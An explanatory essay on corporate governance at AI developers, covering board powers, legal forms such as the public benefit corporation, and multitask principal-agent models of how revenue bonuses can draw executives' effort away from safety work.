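# How the boards of AI developers should balance capability, safety and commercial goals

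## What the board of an AI developer decides

A company's board of directors appoints and dismisses the chief executive, sets executive pay and approves the company's largest decisions. Directors do not run the business from day to day. Most have other jobs, meet a handful of times a year and learn about the company mainly from the managers they oversee.

At a company that trains advanced AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) or Google's parent Alphabet, the board has to ensure that the models become more capable, that they don't cause serious harm, and that the company earns enough to pay for building them, which is very expensive. Directors constantly receive figures on capability and revenue, but their evidence about safety is much weaker. Most of the disagreement about how such a board should work stems from this difference in evidence.

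Anthropic notes, in an explanation of its own governance, that in an ordinary company only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and that companies often pay directors partly in shares. Lawyers have long disputed whether directors may consider the interests of customers or the general public as well as those of stockholders. Whatever the answer, Anthropic says, the mechanisms of accountability all push directors towards the stockholders' financial interests.

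The law leaves directors a good deal of discretion. They owe the company fiduciary duties of care (to inform themselves and deliberate properly) and loyalty (to act for the company and not for themselves). Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a business decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. The Harvard Law Review chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls this rule a bedrock doctrine. A board that holds back a model for three months on safety grounds therefore probably runs little legal risk, even in an ordinary corporation, provided it studied the decision carefully. Shareholders may still vote the directors out, and the company may lose its best engineers.

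### The board's powers

A board's strongest power is choosing the chief executive, because the chief executive hires and directs nearly everyone else. It is also the power that an AI developer's board has used most visibly. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Employees threatened to leave in large numbers for Microsoft. The board reinstated him within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him then left, all without any change to the board's legal powers.

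Directors also decide how much senior executives earn and what their pay depends on. A bonus tied to revenue gives an executive a reason to raise revenue and, according to a formal model in economics, to put less effort into tasks that nobody measures.

The board also approves the budget. An AI developer spends much of it on computing power, the specialised chips and data centres on which it trains models and runs them for customers. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported capital spending of $34.91 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and expected $135–145 billion for the year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the company's stock-market prospectus, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter. The commitments equal about twelve years of revenue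 at that quarter's rate. Revenue had grown 45% in three months, and the burden is lighter than this ratio suggests only if that growth continues. A board that approves such contracts is also deciding how easily later boards will be able to postpone a product, because the company will need revenue to pay for them.

Directors can keep the decision to release a model or delegate it to a committee. At OpenAI, a committee of the controlling foundation's board can halt a release. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Outsiders can learn little about a committee's power from its name, because it may only advise or it may control a release gate, a rule that a model cannot move to the next stage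 until stated safety evidence exists.

Directors need information to use these powers. They cannot act on a failed test, for instance, if they never hear of it. They can ask managers for documents, question staff and bring in outside advisers, but they have to know what to ask for. People outside the board tend to have narrower rights to information. For example, the trustees who elect a majority of Anthropic's directors must receive notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business.

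Boards also decide on mergers and new share issues, and they have a routine for handling conflicts of interest in these decisions. When the rocket company SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, began to examine a merger with the carmaker Tesla in 2026, both boards formed special committees of independent directors. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Rockets Past Estimates and Fuels AI Hype* reports that Elon Musk, who runs both companies, said he could not take part in their discussions because of his conflicts. Setting a product's launch date does not trigger the same procedure, although an executive whose wealth rises with a successful launch also has a personal interest in that decision.

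### How directors observe the three goals

Capability is what a model can do, such as write working software, solve a mathematical problem or carry out a long task without help. Developers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A team can run many benchmarks on each new version of a model. The scores have well-known faults (for example, the model's training data may have included the questions), but they are numerical and frequent, and the team can compare them with the scores competitors publish.

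Commercial goals cover revenue, profit and the value of the company. Managers can follow sales daily, and a listed company publishes its accounts every quarter. Meta's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $64.60 billion, 26% more than a year before. SpaceX's AI segment took in $7.56 billion, up from $813 million a year earlier. Even for a new product, figures are available quickly. Meta's Muse assistant had 10.9 million downloads within 40 days of its launch, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Jumps 3% After-Hours After Q3 Revenue Beats Expectations*.

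Safety here means that a model does not cause serious harm, whether through misuse, by accident or by pursuing goals its developers did not intend. No single number measures this, so directors have to assess it from tests before release, incidents after release and the judgement of experts, who may disagree with one another and may work for the company.

Safety tests can miss rare failures. Suppose a model fails dangerously on a fraction *p* of requests. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5% only once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. A model that passes a thousand tests could therefore still fail on about 3 in 1,000 requests. If customers send a million similar requests a day, that could mean 3,000 dangerous failures daily. The real number could be higher, because the calculation assumes that real use resembles the tests, and people who want to misuse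 a model look for requests that the testers missed.

The most severe harms may have no past incidents to count, so a clean record doesn't show that a model is safe. A model that has never helped anyone build a biological weapon may still be capable of it if no one has yet tried to use it that way. Directors should therefore act on such risks before an incident occurs.

Lesser harms can also take years to appear in a company's accounts. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta recorded a $9.89 billion charge for an agreement with 52 attorneys general to settle litigation over social media and teenagers' mental health. The agreement could cost up to about $18.59 billion in total. The case does not concern advanced AI models, but it illustrates the delay, because Meta had reported revenue from the disputed services every quarter for years before it recorded the charge.

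A broader public purpose is even vaguer. Experts interviewed for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Boston 25 News) thought that the company's governance gives it wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society.

### Where the goals agree and where they conflict

A board's routine decisions may involve no trade-off between capability, safety and commercial goals. Business customers do not want a model that invents figures or leaks confidential data, so work on reliability helps sales. Safety research also needs capable models, since some failures appear only in powerful ones. Anthropic calls public benefit and commercial success "often strongly synergistic". It argues that sales pay for the frontier models its safety researchers study, and that a commercially successful company can draw rivals into a "race to the top", in which they copy its precautions. This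 is a convenient view for a company to take of its own strategy, but it is plausible for most decisions. Anthropic does not extend it to extreme events, and says it changed its governance for that reason.

These goals conflict most visibly over the launch date. Another month of testing means losing a month of sales and perhaps the lead over a competitor. It may also prevent an accident, but one that nobody would have traced to the missing month of testing. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if that reduces shareholder value in the near term, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told reporters that the real test will come if public benefit "becomes costly". She asked whether American developers would rethink their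 models' guardrails under competition from open-source Chinese models that refuse fewer requests.

Safety, capability and commercial work also compete for computing power inside the company, because a chip running a safety experiment is not training the next model or serving a paying customer. They compete for researchers too, who are scarcer than chips. A researcher who understands how a model reasons can use that knowledge to find its dangerous failures or to make it more capable, and managers have to decide which. Staff also have a stake in that decision. *Amoral Drift* argues that employees and suppliers who hold a share of future profits, whom it calls "superstakeholders", may threaten a developer's mission more than conventional shareholders do.

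Some business plans tie revenue so closely to capability that safety is the only separate goal. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's core plan as using AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He also concludes that it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. If he is right, its directors cannot treat slowing down simply as caution, because by the company's own reasoning it could cause the business to fail.

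### From the public to the researchers

The people who would bear the worst harm from an AI model do not hire or instruct the researchers who build it. Several layers of delegation stand between them. At each layer, a principal delegates work to an agent that has its own interests and usually knows more than the principal.

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a mission guardian above the board, a person or body with power over the company that is responsible for its public purpose and does not answer to investors. The guardian chooses some or all of the directors, who choose the chief executive and approve the main budgets. Executives turn these decisions into targets, deadlines and teams, and researchers train and test the models. Information has to travel back up through these layers, so a worrying test result may reach a director as one line in an executive's summary.

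Each layer of oversight also limits what the one above it can do. Anthropic's trustees can elect and remove a majority of the directors, but they have no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. To remove him, they would have to persuade those directors or replace them with others who agreed. Because the independent trust controls the majority of board seats, Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to place Daniela Amodei, its president and the sister of the chief executive, on the committee, which gives an executive a role in selecting the directors who are supposed to oversee executives.

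Accountability is probably weakest at the top. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, and the public does not elect them. *Amoral Drift* cites the company's lawyers, who say that the company and certain large, long-standing stockholders can sue the trustees. The chapter objects that these plaintiffs have little reason to sue a trustee for allowing a strategy that is unsafe but profitable.

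Investors who can vote for directors can hold the board accountable directly. A director at a company with a mission guardian may therefore have two principals who want different things. An ordinary corporation has no guardian, so the public has to rely on legislators, regulators and courts.

### The legal form of the company

American developers have used three legal forms. In an ordinary corporation in Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, shareholders elect the directors, who oversee the company to raise its value for shareholders. A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, and typically only the directors and the state's attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so its board could in principle turn down any amount of revenue without wronging an investor.

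The public benefit corporation (PBC) lies between the two. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit stated in its charter. The Delaware statute does not specify how much weight to give each. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, defines the company's public benefit as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term good of humanity.

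OpenAI is also a PBC, under the control of its nonprofit foundation. It submitted a prospectus confidentially in June 2026 (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*), so investors cannot yet compare its terms with Anthropic's. xAI no longer has a parent board of its own. NewsBreak's *Who Owns xAI in 2026?* describes it as a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX and puts Musk's share of SpaceX's votes at about 82%. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to September lists Texas as its state of incorporation. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have long been ordinary corporations.

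| Developer | Legal form | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation | Boston 25 News, November 2026; no public prospectus |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation (Delaware) | Anthropic, filing of October 2026 |
| Alphabet | Ordinary corporation | Long-standing form, not a 2026 filing |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Long-standing form, not a 2026 filing |
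| Microsoft | Ordinary corporation | Long-standing form, not a 2026 filing |
| xAI | Subsidiary of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation (Texas) | SpaceX, report for the quarter to September 2026 |

It is unclear how much the PBC form changes. Some legal scholars consider it nearly redundant because the business judgment rule already protects directors of ordinary corporations who consider outsiders' interests. The difference may be largest when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Musk's bid for Twitter. He argues that the price was so high that the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong owner for a public forum. Directors of a PBC could have considered who the buyer was as well as the price.

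Boards have little experience to draw on. The public benefit corporations (PBCs) that had already listed their shares, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic. A PBC's directors must consider the public, but only shareholders can sue over the balance that directors strike, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

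## Why effort moves to the goals that are measured

Whatever a company's legal form, its directors depend on executives to do the work and can reward them only for what the directors can observe. Executives therefore tend to neglect tasks that aren't measured, which economists call the multitask problem.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard mathematical account of why effort moves to measured goals. Its leading example is a dispute over paying teachers for their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents, who preferred a fixed wage, expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written expression in favour of the basic skills on the test. The model gives conditions under which the opponents are right. It also helps to explain why so many employment contracts contain no performance pay, which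 earlier theory had struggled to do.

### One task

The earlier theory considered an executive with a single job, and Acemoglu (2024) derives its result in *Career Concerns and Multitasking*. Suppose an executive puts effort *t* into raising revenue, and this effort costs her the equivalent of c·t²/2 in pay. Measured revenue equals her effort plus luck, which has variance s², and the board pays her a fixed salary plus a share *a* of measured revenue. She works until one more unit of effort would cost her as much as it earns her, so she chooses t = a/c.

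If luck played no part, the board would set a = 1 and she would keep the whole of what she added. With luck, a large share also makes her pay unpredictable, and she would want a higher salary to accept that. The best share is

a = 1 / (1 + r·c·s²)

where *r* measures how much she dislikes risk. If c = 1 and r·s² = 1, the best share is one half. Noise reduces the bonus in this model but never removes it.

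### Two tasks

The executive now divides her effort between revenue (t₁) and safety (t₂). A chief executive's effort is mostly attention, and staff and computing power tend to go to whatever she attends to.

Her effort has a private cost C(t₁, t₂), expressed in money. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point, so this cost can fall before it rises. This assumption matters because if all safety work were unpleasant from the start, an executive whom nobody rewarded for it would do none, whatever her bonus on revenue.

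The board sees a noisy signal of the executive's effort on revenue, x₁ = t₁ + ε, where t₁ is the effort and ε is luck, with an average of zero and variance s². For example, revenue may rise because a competitor did badly. The board has no signal of safety effort. It pays the executive a salary *f* plus a bonus a·x₁, where *a* is the strength of incentives, or how much pay changes for each unit of measured performance.

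Because her pay varies with luck, she values it at less than its average. Under the model's assumptions the discount is ½·r·a²·s², and her job is worth

a·t₁ + f − C(t₁, t₂) − ½·r·a²·s²

to her. The company gains benefits B(t₁, t₂) from her work and pays her a·t₁ + f on average. When we add her gain to the company's, the payments cancel, which leaves a total surplus of

B(t₁, t₂) − C(t₁, t₂) − ½·r·a²·s².

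The salary affects only how the two sides divide this surplus, so the board can choose the bonus that maximizes it and then set a salary the executive will accept.

The executive chooses her effort after she learns the bonus. C₁ and C₂ are the costs to her of slightly more effort on revenue and on safety. She increases revenue effort until C₁ = a, the bonus for that extra effort. She increases safety effort until C₂ = 0, where a little more is no longer worthwhile to her for its own sake.

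To see how a larger bonus changes her choices, we need the second derivatives of the cost. C₁₁ is the rate at which revenue effort becomes harder as she does more of it, and C₂₂ is the same for safety. C₁₂ is the amount by which more work on one task makes the other harder. If C₁₂ is positive the tasks are substitutes in effort, as when both draw on the same limited attention. Differentiating her two conditions gives

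change in t₁ = (change in a) / (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)

change in t₂ = −(C₁₂/C₂₂) × (change in t₁).

So each extra unit of revenue effort costs C₁₂/C₂₂ units of safety effort. The board raises the bonus until the gain from a further small increase equals its cost in effort and risk. If B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of slightly more effort on revenue and on safety, the best bonus is

a = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·s²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

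The top of the fraction is the benefit of one more unit of revenue effort, minus the value of the safety effort it displaces. The bottom reflects the cost of risk, which grows with the executive's dislike of risk (*r*), the noise in revenue (s²) and the term in brackets. That term is large when she responds little to a bonus, in which case the company has to expose her to a lot of risk to get a little more work.

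### A worked example

Consider an invented company whose chief executive has the cost function

C = t₁²/2 + t₂²/2 + 0.5·t₁·t₂ − 1.5·(t₁ + t₂).

The squared terms make each task harder as she does more of it. The term 0.5·t₁·t₂ makes the tasks substitutes, and the last term represents her own interest in the work. Let B₁ = 1 and r·s² = 1. Her conditions then give

t₁ = 1 + 4a/3 and t₂ = 1 − 2a/3.

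Without a bonus, she puts one unit of effort into each task. For every unit of effort that a bonus adds to revenue, she puts half a unit less into safety.

Suppose a unit of safety effort is worth B₂ = 2, twice as much as a unit of revenue effort. The half unit of safety effort she gives up is then worth as much as the unit of revenue effort she adds, so the best bonus is zero. The company's benefits are 1 + 2 = 3. Her effort cost is −1.5, because on balance she enjoys the job at this level of effort, and the total surplus is 4.50.

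A board that ignored safety would put B₂ = 0 into the formula and set a bonus of 1/1.75, or 0.57. Revenue effort would rise to 1.76 and safety effort would fall to 0.62. The company's true benefits would still be 3.00, because the revenue gain would offset the safety loss. But her effort would cost her 0.22 more and she would bear risk worth 0.16, so the surplus would fall to 4.12.

This board would probably consider its bonus a success, because the revenue effort it can see has risen by 76%. If the two tasks did not compete for effort, the same bonus would have raised it by only 57%, so the rest of the increase is effort diverted from safety. An increase in measured output after a company introduces a bonus is therefore weak evidence that the bonus was a good idea, unless someone also checks the unmeasured work.

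If safety is worth B₂ = 3, the best bonus is −0.29, so the board would cut the executive's pay as revenue rose to shift her attention towards safety. Her revenue effort would fall to 0.62, her safety effort would rise to 1.19 and the surplus would be 5.60, compared with 5.50 under a fixed salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an agent who can lower measured performance without loss to herself would exploit a negative bonus, for instance by turning customers away. The board would then do best with a fixed salary, which in this example lowers the surplus by only 0.10.

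### What better measurement changes

Measuring revenue more accurately does not solve the problem. If s² were zero, the board could observe revenue effort perfectly. The bottom of the fraction would equal 1, but the top would not change, so with B₂ = 2 the best bonus would still be zero.

Measuring safety helps more, even if the measure is imperfect. The general version of the model has a bonus for each task, and the best bonus on either task depends on the noise in both measures. Suppose the company in the example found a measure of safety effort as noisy as its measure of revenue. With B₂ = 2, it should then pay a bonus of 0.27 on revenue and 0.93 on safety. If the variance of the noise in the safety measure were ten times greater, the bonuses would drop to 0.05 and 0.18. The revenue bonus falls even though revenue is no harder to measure. A board with a poor measure of safety should therefore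 weaken both bonuses, not just the one on safety.

The conclusion is even stronger when the tasks are perfect substitutes, so that the burden on the executive depends only on the total attention she gives to her work. Any bonus on one task then draws all her attention to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate this with a builder who renovates a home. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if the builder neglects these entirely. The best contract is a fixed fee, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

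A fixed fee works in that case because the builder willingly does a certain amount of work and doesn't care how she divides it, so the owner can ask for the division he wants. This implies that flat pay can make a board's instructions more effective, because an executive with no financial stake in revenue has less reason to resist a request to spend more time on safety. But this depends on the executive being willing to work without a bonus. A board that hires someone who cares only about money will get very little work from her this way.

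### When the tasks help each other

The sign of C₁₂ determines whether a revenue bonus harms safety. If work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the tasks are complements in effort. For example, engineers at an AI developer might build tools to diagnose a model's mistakes for paying customers, then use the same tools to find dangerous behaviour with less work.

If the example instead has C = t₁²/2 + t₂²/2 − 0.5·t₁·t₂ − 0.5·(t₁ + t₂), both efforts still equal 1 without a bonus, but each extra unit of revenue effort now raises safety effort by half a unit. With B₂ = 2, the best bonus is 1.14, and a board that ignored safety would set it too low, at 0.57.

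| Case | Bonus on revenue | Revenue effort | Safety effort | Total surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Substitutes, B₂ = 2, best bonus | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.50 |
| Substitutes, B₂ = 2, board ignores safety | 0.57 | 1.76 | 0.62 | 4.12 |
| Substitutes, B₂ = 3, best bonus | −0.29 | 0.62 | 1.19 | 5.60 |
| Complements, B₂ = 2, board ignores safety | 0.57 | 1.76 | 1.38 | 4.64 |
| Complements, B₂ = 2, best bonus | 1.14 | 2.52 | 1.76 | 5.02 |

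Anthropic claims that public benefit and commercial success reinforce each other. That claim is about the benefits of the two tasks, but Holmstrom and Milgrom stress that their formula depends on whether effort on one task makes effort on the other harder for the agent. Two goals can support each other's results and still compete for the same executive's time, in which case a revenue bonus still draws attention away from safety.

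A better version of the argument is that safety work raises revenue directly because customers prefer reliable models, so the bonus rewards some safety work too. In the original example, where the two kinds of effort are substitutes, a larger bonus increases safety effort only if a unit of safety work adds more than half as much to measured revenue as a unit of revenue work. That seems plausible for work that stops a model from inventing figures in a business report, but much less plausible for work that stops it from helping with a biological weapon, since hardly any customer would notice the difference.

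### Changing the job instead of the pay

Boards can also encourage work on a task without rewarding it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's account, a principal can encourage a task either by paying for it or by making competing tasks less attractive.

They apply this to an employee's private business during working hours. The employee compares her bonus with what she earns from private activities, so if the bonus is weaker, she spends more time on them and the employer should ban more of them. They therefore see bureaucracies' rigid rules as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. By the same logic, a board that pays its executives a flat salary should be stricter about their outside investments and side projects. A release gate may work similarly, because it gives an executive who wants the revenue a reason to produce the safety evidence.

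The right strength of a bonus also depends on who owns the assets. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a worker who both produces output and looks after an asset whose value nobody can measure, such as customers' goodwill. If the company owns the asset, it should pay a fixed wage so that the worker doesn't neglect it. A worker who owns the asset already has a reason to protect it, and she needs a strong bonus on output to stop her from being too careful with it.

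An executive with a large shareholding is partly in the owner's position. Her shares would lose value if a safety failure ruined the company's reputation, so she has some reason to prevent one. But they would lose less than the full amount of the harm if much of it fell on people outside the company who were never compensated. Holmstrom and Milgrom also analyse a different remedy, in which the principal divides tasks between two people.

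### When the measure itself is distorted

In the two-task model, the board has no measure of safety. George Baker, an economist at Harvard, examined what happens when a measure exists but gives the wrong amount of credit. As Holmstrom and Milgrom describe his model, an agent knows more than her employer about the circumstances of each decision, but she earns the same reward for an action whether or not it is valuable in those circumstances. She therefore works on the wrong things, and the employer does best to weaken the bonus.

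In an invented example, a sales director deals with two equally common types of customer. Selling to an ordinary customer is worth 1 per unit of effort to the company. Selling to a risky customer, who is likely to misuse the model, is worth nothing once the company has dealt with the consequences. The director can tell them apart but the board can't, and her sales to either type appear in the accounts as worth 1 per unit of effort. Her disutility from effort *t* is t²/2 for either type.

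With a bonus of *a*, the director puts effort *a* into both types of customer. The ideal effort is 1 for ordinary customers and 0 for risky ones, which gives an average surplus of 0.25. A bonus of 1 produces zero surplus, because the wasted effort on risky customers cancels all the gains from ordinary ones. The best bonus is 0.5, which gives half the ideal surplus. If each unit of effort on a risky customer caused a loss of 1, the best bonus would be zero. None of this requires the director to be averse to risk, and nothing in the example is random after she has seen the customer.

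Some agents go further and raise the measure without doing the work it is meant to track. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating. Teams at AI developers have similar opportunities. If a bonus depends on how often a model refuses a fixed list of dangerous requests, a team can train the model to refuse those requests without training it to refuse similar ones. The team can also raise the score by making the model refuse so much that it becomes useless. A board that responds to the multitask problem by tying pay to a new safety score may therefore end up with a distorted measure of safety where it previously had none.

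### Reputation and vague missions

Executives, directors and researchers also work for their reputations, a motive economists call career concerns. Career concerns could in principle make bonuses unnecessary, if people who did good safety work got better jobs later.

Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, set out the basic model, which Holmstrom devised. A manager of unknown talent receives a fixed wage today. Her performance is the sum of her talent, her effort and luck. Future employers observe this performance and pay her according to how talented they think she is. If talent has variance *v* across managers and luck has variance s², she works until

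cost of a little more effort = δ·v/(v + s²)

where δ is the weight she gives to the future. The fraction v/(v + s²) is the part of an unexpectedly good result that employers attribute to talent. They know that she has a reason to work hard and allow for it, so on average she fools nobody. She still has to make the effort, because employers would take a poor result as a sign of low talent.

In *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) apply a model with several tasks to officials in government agencies. They find that pursuing multiple missions weakens the officials' incentives, especially when the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders are unsure which ones the agency is pursuing.

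An extension of the formula gives one reason. Suppose a manager has *n* tasks that all draw on the same talent, and employers see a separate noisy result for each. The fraction becomes v/(n·v + s²), because each result changes employers' opinion of her talent less when they have other evidence. If v, s² and δ all equal 1 and the cost of effort is half the square of her total effort, that total is 0.50 with one task, 0.33 with two and 0.25 with three.

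When a company's goals are vague, outsiders can learn less about its chief executive's talent from its results. If she reports slow revenue growth, they may wonder whether she is a poor manager or chose to concentrate on safety. Working harder therefore does less for her reputation.

Public benefit corporations (PBCs) seem open to this problem, because the law leaves their directors to decide how much each goal should count. Tirole (1993) argues in *The Internal Organization of Government* that an employer with many goals could still create strong incentives by giving each goal an explicit weight and rewarding the total. This is difficult when nobody can measure the goals or nobody has stated their weights. The American Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, has to reduce pollution at a reasonable cost to industry, and what counts as reasonable depends on technology, unemployment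 and even the weather. A PBC could remove some of this vagueness by publishing how it will trade its goals against one another, but it would still have to measure them.

Tirole adds that officials with career concerns organise their work around a mission that may not be the one society wants. A balanced mission may not be in their interest. He also notes that incentives can be stronger where employers can compare an agent with others in a similar position. At AI developers, such comparisons are easier for benchmark scores and sales than for accidents that did not happen. An ambitious researcher or executive therefore has good reason to build a reputation on capability.

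The remedies in Dewatripont and colleagues' economic analysis include specialisation and professional standards. They conclude that specialised officials have stronger incentives and that professionalisation gives an agency a sense of mission. They also find that agencies with several missions receive less autonomy. Having several missions may do less harm when the missions are compatible. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* attributes much of the trouble in agencies with several missions to programmes that require staff to both support and restrain the same target.

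The career-concerns model was built for people on fixed wages, so it probably describes a company's trustees, outside directors and safety staff better than it describes a chief executive with billions of dollars in shares. Concern for her reputation adds little to the financial incentive from those shares.

### Limits of the model for a board

The formula assumes that pay changes linearly with measured performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom justify this with their earlier result, in which an agent adjusts her effort continuously as she watches her results accumulate. Linear pay gives her the same incentive every day of the year. A bonus with a threshold gives an executive who is slightly short of her target in December a very strong reason to launch a product before January, but no reason to do so if she has already reached it. They consider the model best suited to pay over a month, a quarter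 or perhaps a year. It is a poor fit for share options that run for several years and pay out only above a certain price.

Different assumptions can also change the details. Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, study a manager who oversees several projects and find that she may concentrate too much on some of them and take too little risk. They describe the best incentive schemes in their model as generally fragile because these schemes are sensitive to small changes in circumstances. Acemoglu reports that, across occupations, there is little relationship between how noisy a job is and how its contract rewards performance. This is evidence mainly against the risk term in the formula, and less against the claim that effort moves between tasks. A board can rely more on the direction of the result than on any particular number.

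The model also has a single principal, whereas executives at AI developers answer to several. In that case, principals with different objectives may offer incentives that clash, according to a summary of the theory by the Centre for Market and Public Organisation, a research centre at the University of Bristol. In the worked example, suppose that earlier investors gave the chief executive shares whose value rises by 0.57 for each unit of revenue. If the board then pays her a flat salary, believing that it has set the bonus to zero, she will still choose a safety effort of 0.62. To restore the balance, the board would have to offset the shares, for example by changing her holding. It should therefore add up all the ways her wealth depends on revenue before setting her bonus.

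A related problem is whose benefits the board counts. In the formula, B₂ is the value of safety to the principal. If safety effort is worth 2 to society but the company would bear only a quarter of the harm, a board acting for shareholders alone would use B₂ = 0.5. It would set a bonus of 0.43, and safety effort would be 0.71. That bonus is optimal for shareholders, so better contract design would not change it.

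Rare catastrophes fit the model worst. The principal in the model is neutral towards risk, so the only risk in the formula is the variation in the executive's pay. The board can represent a possible catastrophe only by including its average cost in B₂. Suppose that one more unit of safety effort lowers the chance of a disaster by 1 in 1,000. If the disaster would cost 2,000 times as much as a unit of revenue effort is worth, B₂ is 2 and the best bonus is zero. If it would cost 500 times as much, the best bonus is 0.43, and if it would cost 3,000 times as much, the best bonus is −0.29. No board can estimate such a cost to within a factor of six, so it cannot use the formula to choose between these bonuses. And if the company and its customers could not recover from the disaster, an average is the wrong way to value it.

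## The case for a single commercial objective

If a board cannot put a value on safety, one response is to stop requiring it to do so. On this view, directors should pursue the company's long-run value, and legislators, who answer to voters, should set limits on the harm the company may cause.

### Judging a manager with several goals

Michael Jensen, a financial economist at Harvard, gave the best-known version of the argument in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2015), an article from the early 2000s that its publisher put online that year. He criticised stakeholder theory, which holds that managers should serve everyone their company affects. He argued that a manager with several goals and no rule for trading one against another has no principled way to choose, and that nobody can tell afterwards whether she chose well.

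Suppose an executive can launch a model now, with a profit of 10 and a safety score of 4, or wait three months, with a profit of 8 and a safety score of 6. If a point of safety is worth *w* units of profit, waiting is better when 8 + 6*w* > 10 + 4*w*, that is, when *w* > 1. If the board never set *w*, any executive, including a lazy or self-interested one, can defend either decision by choosing a convenient value later.

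Jensen's alternative is "enlightened value maximization". Managers pay attention to employees, customers and neighbours, as stakeholder theory recommends, but settle conflicts between these groups by choosing what maximises the company's long-run value. A launch that raises this quarter's revenue but ruins the company in two years would fail this test. Jensen leaves it to the government to deal with harms that the company does not pay for.

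Jensen's logic does not quite rule out a safety goal, because a weighted total of profit and safety is also a single objective, as is a strict order of priority between them. OpenAI's charter sets such an order, as Fried and Reiter (2026) explain in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. On safety and security issues, its directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. One can judge a director against that rule, at least where people agree on what counts as a safety issue. Jensen's criticism applies more strongly to Anthropic, whose charter sets no such priority.

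### Raising money for a company with several masters

*Corporate Governance* (Tirole, 2001) identifies three obstacles to running a company for all its stakeholders. Managers would lack a clear mission, groups that shared control would deadlock, and the company would find it harder to raise money. Unclear missions are a familiar problem in government agencies. Deadlock is a risk wherever people with different interests can each block a decision.

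The financing problem follows from a simple model, which Tirole (2000) sets out in the working-paper version of *Corporate Governance*. An entrepreneur has cash *A* and a project that costs *I*, so she needs I − A from investors. The project earns *R* if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds with probability *p* if she works hard and *q* if she doesn't, but slacking gives her a private benefit worth *B*. To make her work hard, her reward for success, *w*, must satisfy

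(p − q)·w ≥ B.

Investors can have only what remains, so the most she can promise them on average is

p·(R − B/(p − q)).

Tirole calls this the pledgeable income. Investors fund the project only if it is at least I − A.

For example, a project might cost $14 billion and earn $20 billion if it succeeds. The entrepreneur has $2 billion, *p* is 0.8, *q* is 0.4 and *B* is $2 billion. Her reward must be at least $5 billion, which leaves a pledgeable income of $12 billion, exactly what she needs to raise. If a guardian will block one successful product in ten because it is dangerous, the two probabilities fall to 0.72 and 0.36, and her reward has to rise to $5.56 billion. The pledgeable income then drops to $10.4 billion, so investors refuse to fund the project. It would still have earned $14.4 billion on average, more than its cost, and the guardian would have made it safer.

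Evidence from AI developers is mixed. Fried and Reiter report that SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, made new funding for OpenAI conditional on removing the cap on investors' profits. But Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation in February 2026, despite its trust's power over the board. Its investors may have thought the trust would rarely cost them much.

Tirole defines corporate governance as the design of institutions that make managers take account of stakeholders' welfare, and he accepts that shareholder control biases decisions. He writes that economists who defend this control implicitly assume that powerful contracts or laws protect everyone else. The protections he considers include covenants (contractual limits on what a company may do) and exit options. A business customer of an AI developer can negotiate a covenant or move to a competitor, but someone harmed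 by a stranger's use of the model can do neither.

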